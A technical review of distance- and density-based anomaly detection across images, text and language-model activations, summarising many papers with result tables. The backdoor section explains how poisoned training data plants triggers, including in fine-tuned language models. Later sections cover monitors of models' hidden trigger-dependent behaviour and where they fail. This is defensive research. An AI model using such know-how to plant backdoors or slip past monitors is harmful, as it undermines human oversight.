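An attacker who can add examples to a training set can plant a backdoor, which makes the trained model give an answer the attacker chose when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model behaves normally. The model learns the trigger as a feature, so the poisoned examples tend to get similar embeddings. Defenders therefore look for a suspicious cluster inside a class.

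An early defence, activation clustering, used k-means to split each class in two. If the halves were very unequal in size, it treated the smaller one as poisoned. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, replaced this rule about size with a test of what a cluster does to the classifier. Their method, CCA-UD, has four steps:

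1. Reduce the embeddings of each class to two dimensions with UMAP and run DBSCAN on them, with minPts = 20 and ε = 0.8. The few noise points count as poisoned.
2. Compute the mean of each cluster in the original embedding space, and subtract the mean of some images of that class known to be clean.
3. Add this difference to the embeddings of clean images from the other classes.
4. If the classifier now assigns most of those images to the cluster's class, treat the whole cluster as poisoned.

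In a poisoned cluster, the difference contains the trigger's features, which the backdoored model responds to. In a clean cluster, it contains only ordinary variation within the class, such as a different style of handwriting, which should not make the model classify a 3 as a 7. This distinction matters because clean classes often split into several clusters too.

The table shows results on handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger. CCA-UD's false-alarm rate was about 5% throughout, the level Guo and colleagues had set on clean data.

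| Share of the class that is poisoned | Activation clustering, AUROC | CCA-UD, AUROC | CCA-UD, poisoned images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.563 | 0.949 | 90.8% |
| 9.6% | 0.757 | 0.999 | 99.9% |
| 18.6% | 0.997 | 1.000 | 100% |
| 35.9% | 0.998 | 1.000 | 100% |
| 55.0% | 0.001 | 1.000 | 100% |

The older method uses k-means, which handles very unequal clusters badly, so it misses small poisoned groups. It also assumes the smaller cluster is the poisoned one, so it mislabels nearly every image once poisoned images outnumber clean ones. CCA-UD avoids both problems, but it needs class labels, full access to the trained model and some images known to be clean.

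Later work deals with data that have no classes. CLIP is a model that learns from pairs of images and captions, and an attacker can plant a backdoor in it by poisoning 0.01% of the pairs. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that the poisoned images lie close together and far from clean ones. In their dataset of 2.3 million pairs, 0.01% is about 230 images, easily enough to mask one another in a search for 16 neighbours. They avoided this by comparing each image only with a random batch of 1,024. A poisoned image then has about a 90% chance of being the only one in its batch, in which case its nearest neighbours are distant clean images.

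Sampling works here because it amounts to raising k. Sixteen neighbours in a sample of 1,024 correspond to about 36,000 in the full set of 2.3 million, far more than the number of poisoned images. By the same reasoning, masking should begin when poisoned images make up more than about 1.6% of the data. Huang and colleagues did find that the kNN distance of poisoned images fell sharply as the poisoning rate rose, but that local detectors still worked at rates of up to 10%.

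With a ResNet-50 encoder, the kNN distance reached an AUROC of at least 96.7% against all ten attacks tested. With a vision transformer, it ranged from 69.2% to 99.7%, and the two lowest values were for attacks that succeeded on only 19% and 36% of inputs. Removing the most anomalous 10% of the data and retraining brought the success rate of most attacks below 1%. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, that means discarding about 230,000 pairs to remove 230 poisoned ones. Discarding this data hardly affected the model's accuracy, partly because web data contain many useless images, such as notices that a picture is no longer available.

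The same search found a group that apparently nobody had planted. Similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, appeared 798 times in the dataset. Huang and colleagues recovered a trigger pattern related to these pictures from two trained models, one of them publicly released. The pattern changed the models' answers on 92% and 99% of test images.

Text used to fine-tune language models needs a different rule. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, observed that poisoned responses share a planted sentence, while clean responses vary. They represent each response by its word frequencies, run k-means, keep the most scattered cluster and delete the rest. At poisoning rates as low as 1%, the two kinds of response are hard to separate, so a filter first selects for clustering the examples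 whose responses differ markedly from those of a small reference model. In translation tests, the method caught 96% to 100% of poisoned examples with a false-alarm rate of about 0%. As described, though, the rule deletes examples whenever k-means finds more than one cluster among those selected, even if none is poisoned.

*BackdoorIDS* (2026) applies density clustering to a single input at inference time. It masks progressively more of an image, embeds each masked version and runs DBSCAN on the sequence of embeddings. The embeddings should form one cluster if the image is clean. If it is backdoored, they stay close together while the trigger dominates, then jump once it no longer does, so DBSCAN splits them into separate clusters. A smaller DBSCAN radius detects more backdoored images but also splits more clean sequences, causing more false alarms.

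### Inputs made to look normal

An adversary can also optimise inputs so that their embeddings lie in normal regions. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) measured how badly this affects a nearest-neighbour detector for defects in photographs of industrial products. The detector used DINOv2 embeddings, with a handful of normal images as its reference set. After deliberate changes to the images in one dataset, normal images tended to score as more anomalous than defective ones. This is a worst case, because the tests assumed an adversary with full knowledge of the detector.

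Their defence leaves the encoder unchanged. It raised AUROC under attack by about 27 percentage points and lowered it by no more than 3 on unaltered images. The defence also remained effective when the adversary took it into account.

Another approach is to train the detector itself to withstand adversarial attacks. *RODEO* (2025) tested this on CIFAR-10, using each class in turn as the normal data. AUROC averaged 87.4% on unaltered images, 85.6% against an adversary who could not see inside the model, and 69.3% under the strongest attack.

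## Measured performance on images, text and language-model activations

On non-adversarial images and text, the kNN distance's performance at detecting OOD inputs ranges from nearly perfect to worse than chance. The encoder and the kind of OOD input explain much of that range.

### Near and far photographs

In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the kNN distance with nine established detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table shows FPR95 for three of the detectors. ReAct caps unusually large activations and then scores the input from the classifier's output.

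| OOD images | kNN distance | Softmax confidence | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 11.9% | 67.1% | 46.6% |
| NINCO (objects outside ImageNet's classes) | 42.5% | 60.9% | 41.8% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 62.6% | 53.9% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-O | 64.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| OpenImage-O | 65.9% | 68.2% | 55.4% |
| SUN (scenes) | 72.1% | 70.1% | 46.0% |
| Places (scenes) | 80.0% | 72.9% | 54.5% |
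| Average | 57.1% | 70.4% | 53.6% |

The kNN distance beat every other method on close-ups of textures, which look little like photographs of objects. It did slightly worse than plain softmax confidence on the two sets of scene images.

ImageNet-O also makes the kNN distance's average look better. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues explain in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) that the designers of ImageNet-O picked images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigns to a wrong class, so detectors that use the classifier's output are almost bound to fail on it. Without ImageNet-O, ReAct averages 45.9% and the kNN distance 55.8%.

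*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the weak performance on near-OOD images to the reference set. Most stored embeddings lie near the centre of the data, but a few lie so far out that near-OOD images are closer to them than ID images are. For each coordinate, the method sets a limit at the distance from the mean that covers a chosen percentage of training images, and moves any stored value beyond the limit back to it. If the mean is 0 and the limit is 1, a stored value of 3 becomes 1. An OOD input at 2.5 is then 1.5 away from it in that coordinate instead of 0.5.

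With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this change lowered the FPR95 of the kNN distance on iNaturalist by 5.65 percentage points and did not worsen detection on textures. It takes little compute because it alters only the stored vectors.

### Why handwritten digits can pass as normal

Far-OOD images are not always easy to detect. Peng and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and found that the kNN distance accepted nearly a third of handwritten digits as in-distribution at a 5% false-alarm rate. They proposed D-KNN to fix this. Energy is a score computed from all the classifier's outputs together. The figures are again FPR95.

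| OOD images | kNN distance | D-KNN | Energy | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31.3% | 2.3% | 0.01% | 100.0% |
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 23.0% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 100.0% |
| House numbers | 42.1% | 32.0% | 87.2% | 44.3% |
| Textures | 41.0% | 35.6% | 85.3% | 42.3% |
| Average over seven sets | 36.8% | 26.7% | 50.6% | 72.1% |

The proposed explanation is based on neural collapse, in which the embeddings of each class shrink towards the class mean late in training. Nearly all the variation then lies in the few directions that separate the classes. A digit's embedding can be close to a class in those directions and differ from it only in the others, by too little to affect the total distance.

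D-KNN therefore measures distance separately in the two groups of directions. It scales each embedding to length 1, uses PCA to split it into a main part and a remainder, and computes a kNN distance for each part. It then standardises each distance using its mean and standard deviation on the training data, and takes a weighted average of the two.

Suppose normal inputs have a typical distance of 0.50 in the main directions, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 0.05 in the remaining ones, with a standard deviation of 0.01. An OOD input with distances of 0.50 and 0.15 has a total distance of 0.52, barely above the typical total of 0.50 for normal inputs. After standardisation, its distance in the remaining directions is ten standard deviations above average.

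Mahalanobis distance also gives extra weight to directions in which normal data hardly varies, yet it accepted every digit, so the extra weight cannot be the whole explanation. The standard version doesn't scale embeddings to length 1, which may partly explain the difference.

Peng and colleagues also warn that scores based on the classifier's output tend to fail on simple images, but in their table Energy, one such score, detects nearly every digit. It fails on house numbers and textures. An operator who expected blank or very simple images could run both kinds of detector, but this would cause more false alarms.

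D-KNN helps less when the OOD images are not handwriting. The two handwritten sets account for about 70% of its average improvement on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, D-KNN lowered the average FPR95 only from 57.1% to 54.6%, and FPR95 rose on ImageNet-O (from 64.9% to 74.5%) and on textures (from 11.9% to 15.9%). D-KNN did help with simulated sensor failure, raising AUROC from a baseline of 79.7% to 94.9% when the OOD images were ordinary ones with Gaussian noise added.

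Peng and colleagues offer a proof that the detection error vanishes as the spread of normal scores shrinks. The proof assumes that OOD inputs score higher on average by a fixed gap, which is in doubt for an unknown input. It also bounds only the false alarms, because it doesn't limit how widely the OOD scores vary.

### OOD images from inside ImageNet

Rozumnyi and colleagues built a harder test from labeling mistakes in ImageNet. Earlier annotators had rechecked the 50,000 validation images and assigned none of the 1,000 classes to 2,597 of them. Two new annotators independently examined each of these images, using a language model's description, a reverse image search and examples of similar classes. If they disagreed, a third joined them, and they kept the image only if all three then agreed.

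The result, Fi-ImageNet-1k, has 655 images of 522 kinds of object outside ImageNet's classes. One image shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. More than half the images show a close relative of their original class, such as another breed or species. All the images come from the same collection as the ID images, so a detector cannot use a difference in photographic style.

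The table shows FPR95 for five of the eight encoders. The third column measures the angle between an embedding and the nearest class mean.

| Encoder | kNN distance | Angle to nearest class mean | Softmax confidence | Best of 21 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.5% | 86.1% | 85.8% | 80.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 83.5% | 78.5% | 78.3% | 69.0% |
| DINOv2 | 76.0% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 68.7% |
| EVA02-L | 75.3% | 67.9% | 70.5% | 65.0% |
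| DINOv3 | 84.0% | 67.5% | 80.2% | 64.4% |

With ResNet-50, the kNN distance was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 54.1%. Across the eight encoders, the kNN distance had a higher FPR95 than softmax confidence on seven. The angle to the nearest class mean beat the kNN distance on all eight, even though it requires storing only 1,000 vectors. For classes this compact, replacing each cluster with its centre does not seem to hurt detection. The best detector was usually a version of Mahalanobis distance applied to embeddings scaled to length 1.

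With only 655 images, each FPR95 is uncertain by up to 3.9 percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the gap between this test and the others. With EVA02-L, the best detector had an FPR95 of 65.0% on this test, 16.9% on NINCO and 1.2% on iNaturalist plants. Liu and colleagues used iNaturalist as their near-OOD set, so "near" covers very different levels of difficulty.

Better encoders help, but a detector can still fail to use the necessary information that an encoder contains. Rozumnyi and colleagues showed this with models such as CLIP, which place images and text in one space. They compared each image with the names of the 1,000 known classes and with a list of names for other things. They weighted each name by e raised to 100 times its cosine similarity with the image, and the score is the known names' share of the total weight. For example, if there were only one known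 name, with a cosine of 0.30, and one other name, with a cosine of 0.32, the other name would count e² ≈ 7.4 times as much, and the score would be 12%.

The average FPR95 over eight models was 74.6% with other names drawn from a dictionary, 58.6% with names of close relatives that a language model had suggested for each class, and 13.8% with the true names of the objects in the test. The models could mostly pick out the unfamiliar objects when given their names, but an operator would not know those names in advance.

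### Mislabelled test images

Some benchmark images labelled OOD contain a known class. A good detector accepts them, but each acceptance counts as a miss. Suppose 20% of the images labelled OOD are really ID, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate misses 10% of the real OOD images. It will accept about 95% of the mislabelled images, so its measured miss rate will be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 95% = 27%, of which 19 percentage points come from the mislabelled images.

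Many images in popular OOD test sets contain ImageNet objects. The NINCO paper sampled 400 images from each of 11 such sets and removed every image that contained an ImageNet object, which left 2,715 of the 4,400. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared the full sets with these cleaned samples, using EVA02-L and the best detector for each.

| OOD set | Images kept, of 400 | FPR95, full set | FPR95, cleaned sample |
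|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 383 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Textures | 288 | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| Places | 153 | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 172 | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| Average over 11 sets | 247 | 22.6% | 12.2% |

Cleaning almost halved the average. It also changes how to interpret the kNN distance's 80.0% on Places in the earlier comparison, because many of those scenes presumably contained objects the classifier knew. The low figures are somewhat optimistic because the cleaned samples are small and Rozumnyi and colleagues chose each best detector using the test results.

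Careful relabelling doesn't fully remove the difficulty. The new team found a valid ImageNet object in 197 of the 474 images that the earlier annotators had placed outside ImageNet's classes.

### Text embeddings

In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2026) ran ten detectors on 33 kinds of text embedding, most of them from language models. They made 12 test sets from labelled text collections by treating some categories as normal and others as anomalous. They trained the detectors only on normal text. The table gives the AUROC of six detectors, averaged over the test sets. The last three detectors train a neural network on the embeddings. An autoencoder, for example, learns to compress and reconstruct normal embeddings, and scores an input by its reconstruction error.

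| Detector | Average over all embeddings | Best embedding for each test set |
|---|---|---|
| kNN distance, k = 3 | 77.7% | 90.7% |
| LOF, k = 30 | 78.3% | 88.2% |
| One-class support vector machine | 74.7% | 89.7% |
| Autoencoder | 78.9% | 89.5% |
| DPAD | 75.1% | 87.3% |
| Deep SVDD | 70.1% | 85.0% |

The neural detectors had no advantage over the older ones. Xiao and Fan suggest that a good language-model embedding already does what a neural detector would otherwise have to do. The kNN distance leads only in the right-hand column, where the best of 33 embeddings was chosen for each test set using its labels. An operator without labelled anomalies can expect results closer to the middle column, where the autoencoder and LOF are slightly ahead.

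Results varied far more between test sets than between these detectors. Each cell in the next table gives the average result over all embeddings, followed by the best result.

| Normal text | Anomalous text | kNN distance | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia entries on one kind of subject (five test sets) | Four other kinds | 84–95%, 98–100% | 88–97%, 98–100% |
| News about earnings and acquisitions | Other news | 85%, 97% | 81%, 94% |
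| Emails from two busy accounts at Enron | Emails from accounts with one message | 79%, 93% | 81%, 95% |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 75%, 95% | 77%, 94% |
| Positive sentences about films | Negative ones | 69%, 80% | 65%, 72% |
| Posts on 19 newsgroup topics | Items for sale | 59%, 75% | 55%, 71% |
| Positive film reviews | Negative ones | 57%, 73% | 54%, 65% |
| Abstracts in psychology | Abstracts in other fields | 56%, 81% | 62%, 73% |

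Anomalies on a clearly different subject are easy to find. But when positive film reviews are the normal class, a negative review discusses the same things in much the same vocabulary, so its embedding lies among the normal ones.

The choice of embedding often matters more than the choice of detector. On spam, AUROC averaged over the ten detectors ranged from 40% with GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors from 2014, to 91% with a version of LLaMA-2 fine-tuned to produce embeddings. When AUROC was averaged over embeddings, it ranged from 60% to 82% across detectors. On film reviews, however, every embedding did poorly, and the choice of detector mattered slightly more than the choice of embedding.

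A language model produces a vector for each word or part of a word, and how the operator reduces these to one vector also affects performance. On the psychology abstracts, averaging the vectors of the fine-tuned LLaMA-2 gave a mean AUROC of 50%, while using only the last vector gave 67%.

A poor embedding can reverse the ranking. With embeddings from BERT, an early language model, the kNN distance had an AUROC of 33% on spam and 38% on the psychology abstracts, so the anomalous texts were usually closer to the reference set than new normal texts were.

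Xiao and Fan also prompted two language models with 100 normal texts and asked for an anomaly score for each new text. On the same reduced test sets, Mistral 7B averaged 56% when prompted, while the kNN distance on embeddings from a Mistral model averaged 79%. Prompting did better on positive and negative sentences about films, scoring 82% against 54% for the kNN distance. Both prompted models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well prompting a current model would work.

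### Activations of language models

A detector can also look for unusual behaviour by a language model itself. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule of thumb if it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The detectors had to recognise the Bob-like prompts from the model's activations, the vectors it computes at each layer.

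The reference set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with 12 other names of each kind. Normal test prompts therefore also differed from the reference set, and the detector had to distinguish that harmless difference from the one it was meant to detect. The table gives AUROC after combining the scores from different layers.

| Task | LOF, Mistral 7B | LOF, Llama 3.1 8B | Mahalanobis distance, Llama 3.1 8B |
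|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 | 0.491 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.846 | 0.583 | 0.517 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.658 | 0.488 | 0.541 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.572 | 0.365 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.532 |

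Detection was near-perfect on most arithmetic tasks for both models, and LOF averaged 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama over all their tasks. On the hemisphere, science and implication tasks, Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name on the test questions, so there was little to detect, and low scores there do not show that the detector failed.

Llama did learn the difference on city populations and sentiment, but LOF still scored near chance on both. Sentiment is the clearer failure, because in the population task the correct answers to normal questions were all "true" for the easy questions and all "false" for the hard ones. That shift alone could make normal prompts look unusual, although LOF handled the same shift on Mistral.

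Mistral's activations did contain the missing information about sentiment. A method that also used the unlabelled test prompts reached 0.975, compared with 0.658 for LOF. It rescales the activations so that normal prompts vary equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the test prompts as a group vary more. LOF scores each prompt without using information about how the test prompts vary as a group.

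Changing the scoring rule alone made little difference. The AUROCs of LOF and Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. The separation between the two kinds of prompt mattered more. Johnston and colleagues measured it by dividing the squared distance between the two groups' mean activations by the total variance, and no Mahalanobis detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01.

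High scores also need careful interpretation. In an earlier version of the data, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every anomalous one used Bob. Detection was easier on nearly every task, probably because the detectors were responding to an unfamiliar name. Using more names reduced this effect but may not have removed it. On modular addition, Mistral had hardly learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name, yet LOF still distinguished normal from anomalous prompts with an AUROC of 0.999.

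### Whether a flag predicts an error

The faulty rule of thumb sometimes gives the same answer as the correct method. On Mistral, LOF recognised Bob-like prompts with an AUROC of 0.841 when the two answers agreed and 0.807 when they differed. LOF was thus about as likely to flag a prompt when the rule gave the right answer as when it gave a wrong one.

In medical images too, an unusual input is not necessarily misclassified. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then used images with a ruler or an annotation as OOD inputs. The table shows the range of AUROC over two networks and both kinds of image.

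| Detector | Recognising OOD images | Recognising wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 72.5–77.1% | 52.2–62.1% |
| Softmax confidence | 49.3–55.8% | 62.0–66.3% |

Anthony and Kamnitsas edited the rulers and annotations out of all 478 OOD images by hand to see how these marks affected the diagnoses. In some cases the mark had made the classifier more confident, which explains why softmax confidence misses such images. Some diagnoses were correct only when the mark was present. An error count treats these as successes, even though the classifier was relying on something with no medical meaning.

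Filtering by Mahalanobis distance removed many OOD images, but the remaining diagnoses were sometimes less accurate overall than the full set. Filtering by softmax confidence improved accuracy but barely reduced the share of OOD images. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both filters and accepting that doctors will have to review more images. They did not test the kNN distance, but Krumpl and colleagues' ImageNet results suggest that it has the same limitation as Mahalanobis distance, because it detected OOD images well but classification mistakes poorly.

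A distance-based filter can be of very little help to a system that must not overlook people. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, used YOLOv8, a model that draws boxes around objects, to find people in everyday photographs from the COCO collection. It found 64.3% of the people. They then rejected photographs whose kNN distance exceeded a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. In the remaining photographs, YOLOv8 found 65.1% of the people.

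A monitor trained on examples of YOLOv8's failures raised this to 84.5%. It compares YOLOv8's internal features with an embedding from DINO, a general-purpose image encoder, and rejects the photograph if the two disagree. YOLOv8 probably missed the people in these photographs because they were small or partly hidden. This is common in the training data, so a distance-based detector has no basis for rejecting the photographs.

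The trained monitor's advantage over the kNN distance shrank on images that really were unfamiliar. Across six image sets (cartoons, sketches, paintings, craft objects, tattoos and bad-weather scenes), YOLOv8 found an average of 34.2% of the people in images the trained monitor accepted and 32.8% in images the kNN distance accepted. The kNN distance was ahead on sketches and craft objects. Neither filter made the system safe on these sets, since YOLOv8 still missed about two thirds of the people in the accepted images.

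### What these scores imply for noise labels

Researchers seldom test the noise labels of DBSCAN or HDBSCAN* as detectors. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors and Xiao and Fan tested ten, but neither study included these labels. In a rare test of HDBSCAN, Zhong and colleagues ranked the actions of AI agents by strength of cluster membership instead of using the noise label.

DBSCAN* labels an input as noise when its kNN distance exceeds ε, so some kNN results apply to it exactly. If an operator adds inputs to the reference set one at a time, sets minPts to k + 1 and chooses ε to flag 5% of normal inputs, the miss rate equals the FPR95 of the kNN distance. On Fi-ImageNet-1k with a ResNet-50, the miss rate would be 91.5%. Ordinary DBSCAN with the same ε also accepts border points, so it flags fewer inputs and misses at least as many OOD inputs.

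An ε taken from a bend in a plot will usually give a false-alarm rate that the published figures do not cover. To compare the resulting noise label with a published AUROC, an operator can treat the label as a score with two values. Its AUROC is then 1 − (f + m)/2, where f is the false-alarm rate and m is the miss rate. A label that flags 20% of normal inputs and misses 10% of OOD inputs has an AUROC of 0.85. When HDBSCAN labelled 82.9% of MNIST digits as noise, a detector built on that label could not have exceeded an AUROC of about 0.59, even if it had caught every OOD input.

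The kNN and LOF results are a weaker guide to how HDBSCAN* will perform, because the label it gives an input also depends on which clusters it selects. They can suggest which encoders and OOD inputs will be difficult, but not how many normal inputs HDBSCAN* will reject.

Retraining the encoder can change that number a great deal. In *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025) compared the language model RoBERTa-Large's embeddings of tweets before and after fine-tuning it to recognise offensive language. They sorted the tweets by a single measure, divided its range into 40 overlapping slices and ran HDBSCAN within each slice, with a minimum cluster size of 2. The table shows the share of tweets that HDBSCAN excluded as noise, among those that all five human annotators labelled the same way.

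| Measure used for slicing | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Direction between the two class means | 8.3% | 20.0% |
| First principal component | 9.3% | 20.3% |
| Two random directions | 1.2%, 2.3% | 10.5%, 7.1% |
| Length of the embedding | 19.1% | 9.4% |
| Greatest distance from a training tweet | 5.7% | 2.1% |

Fine-tuning raised the share of tweets labelled as noise under four of the measures and lowered it under two. All the tweets came from the same collection as the training data, so a detector that flagged the noise points would have raised only false alarms. The shares come from clustering within slices, and clustering all the tweets at once could give different results.

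The noise label also did not consistently mark the tweets that the model was more likely to misclassify. The fine-tuned model classified 95% of the unanimous tweets correctly, but only 62% of those that split the annotators three to two. When the slices were based on embedding length, HDBSCAN excluded 9.4% of the unanimous tweets as noise and 5.6% of the disputed ones.
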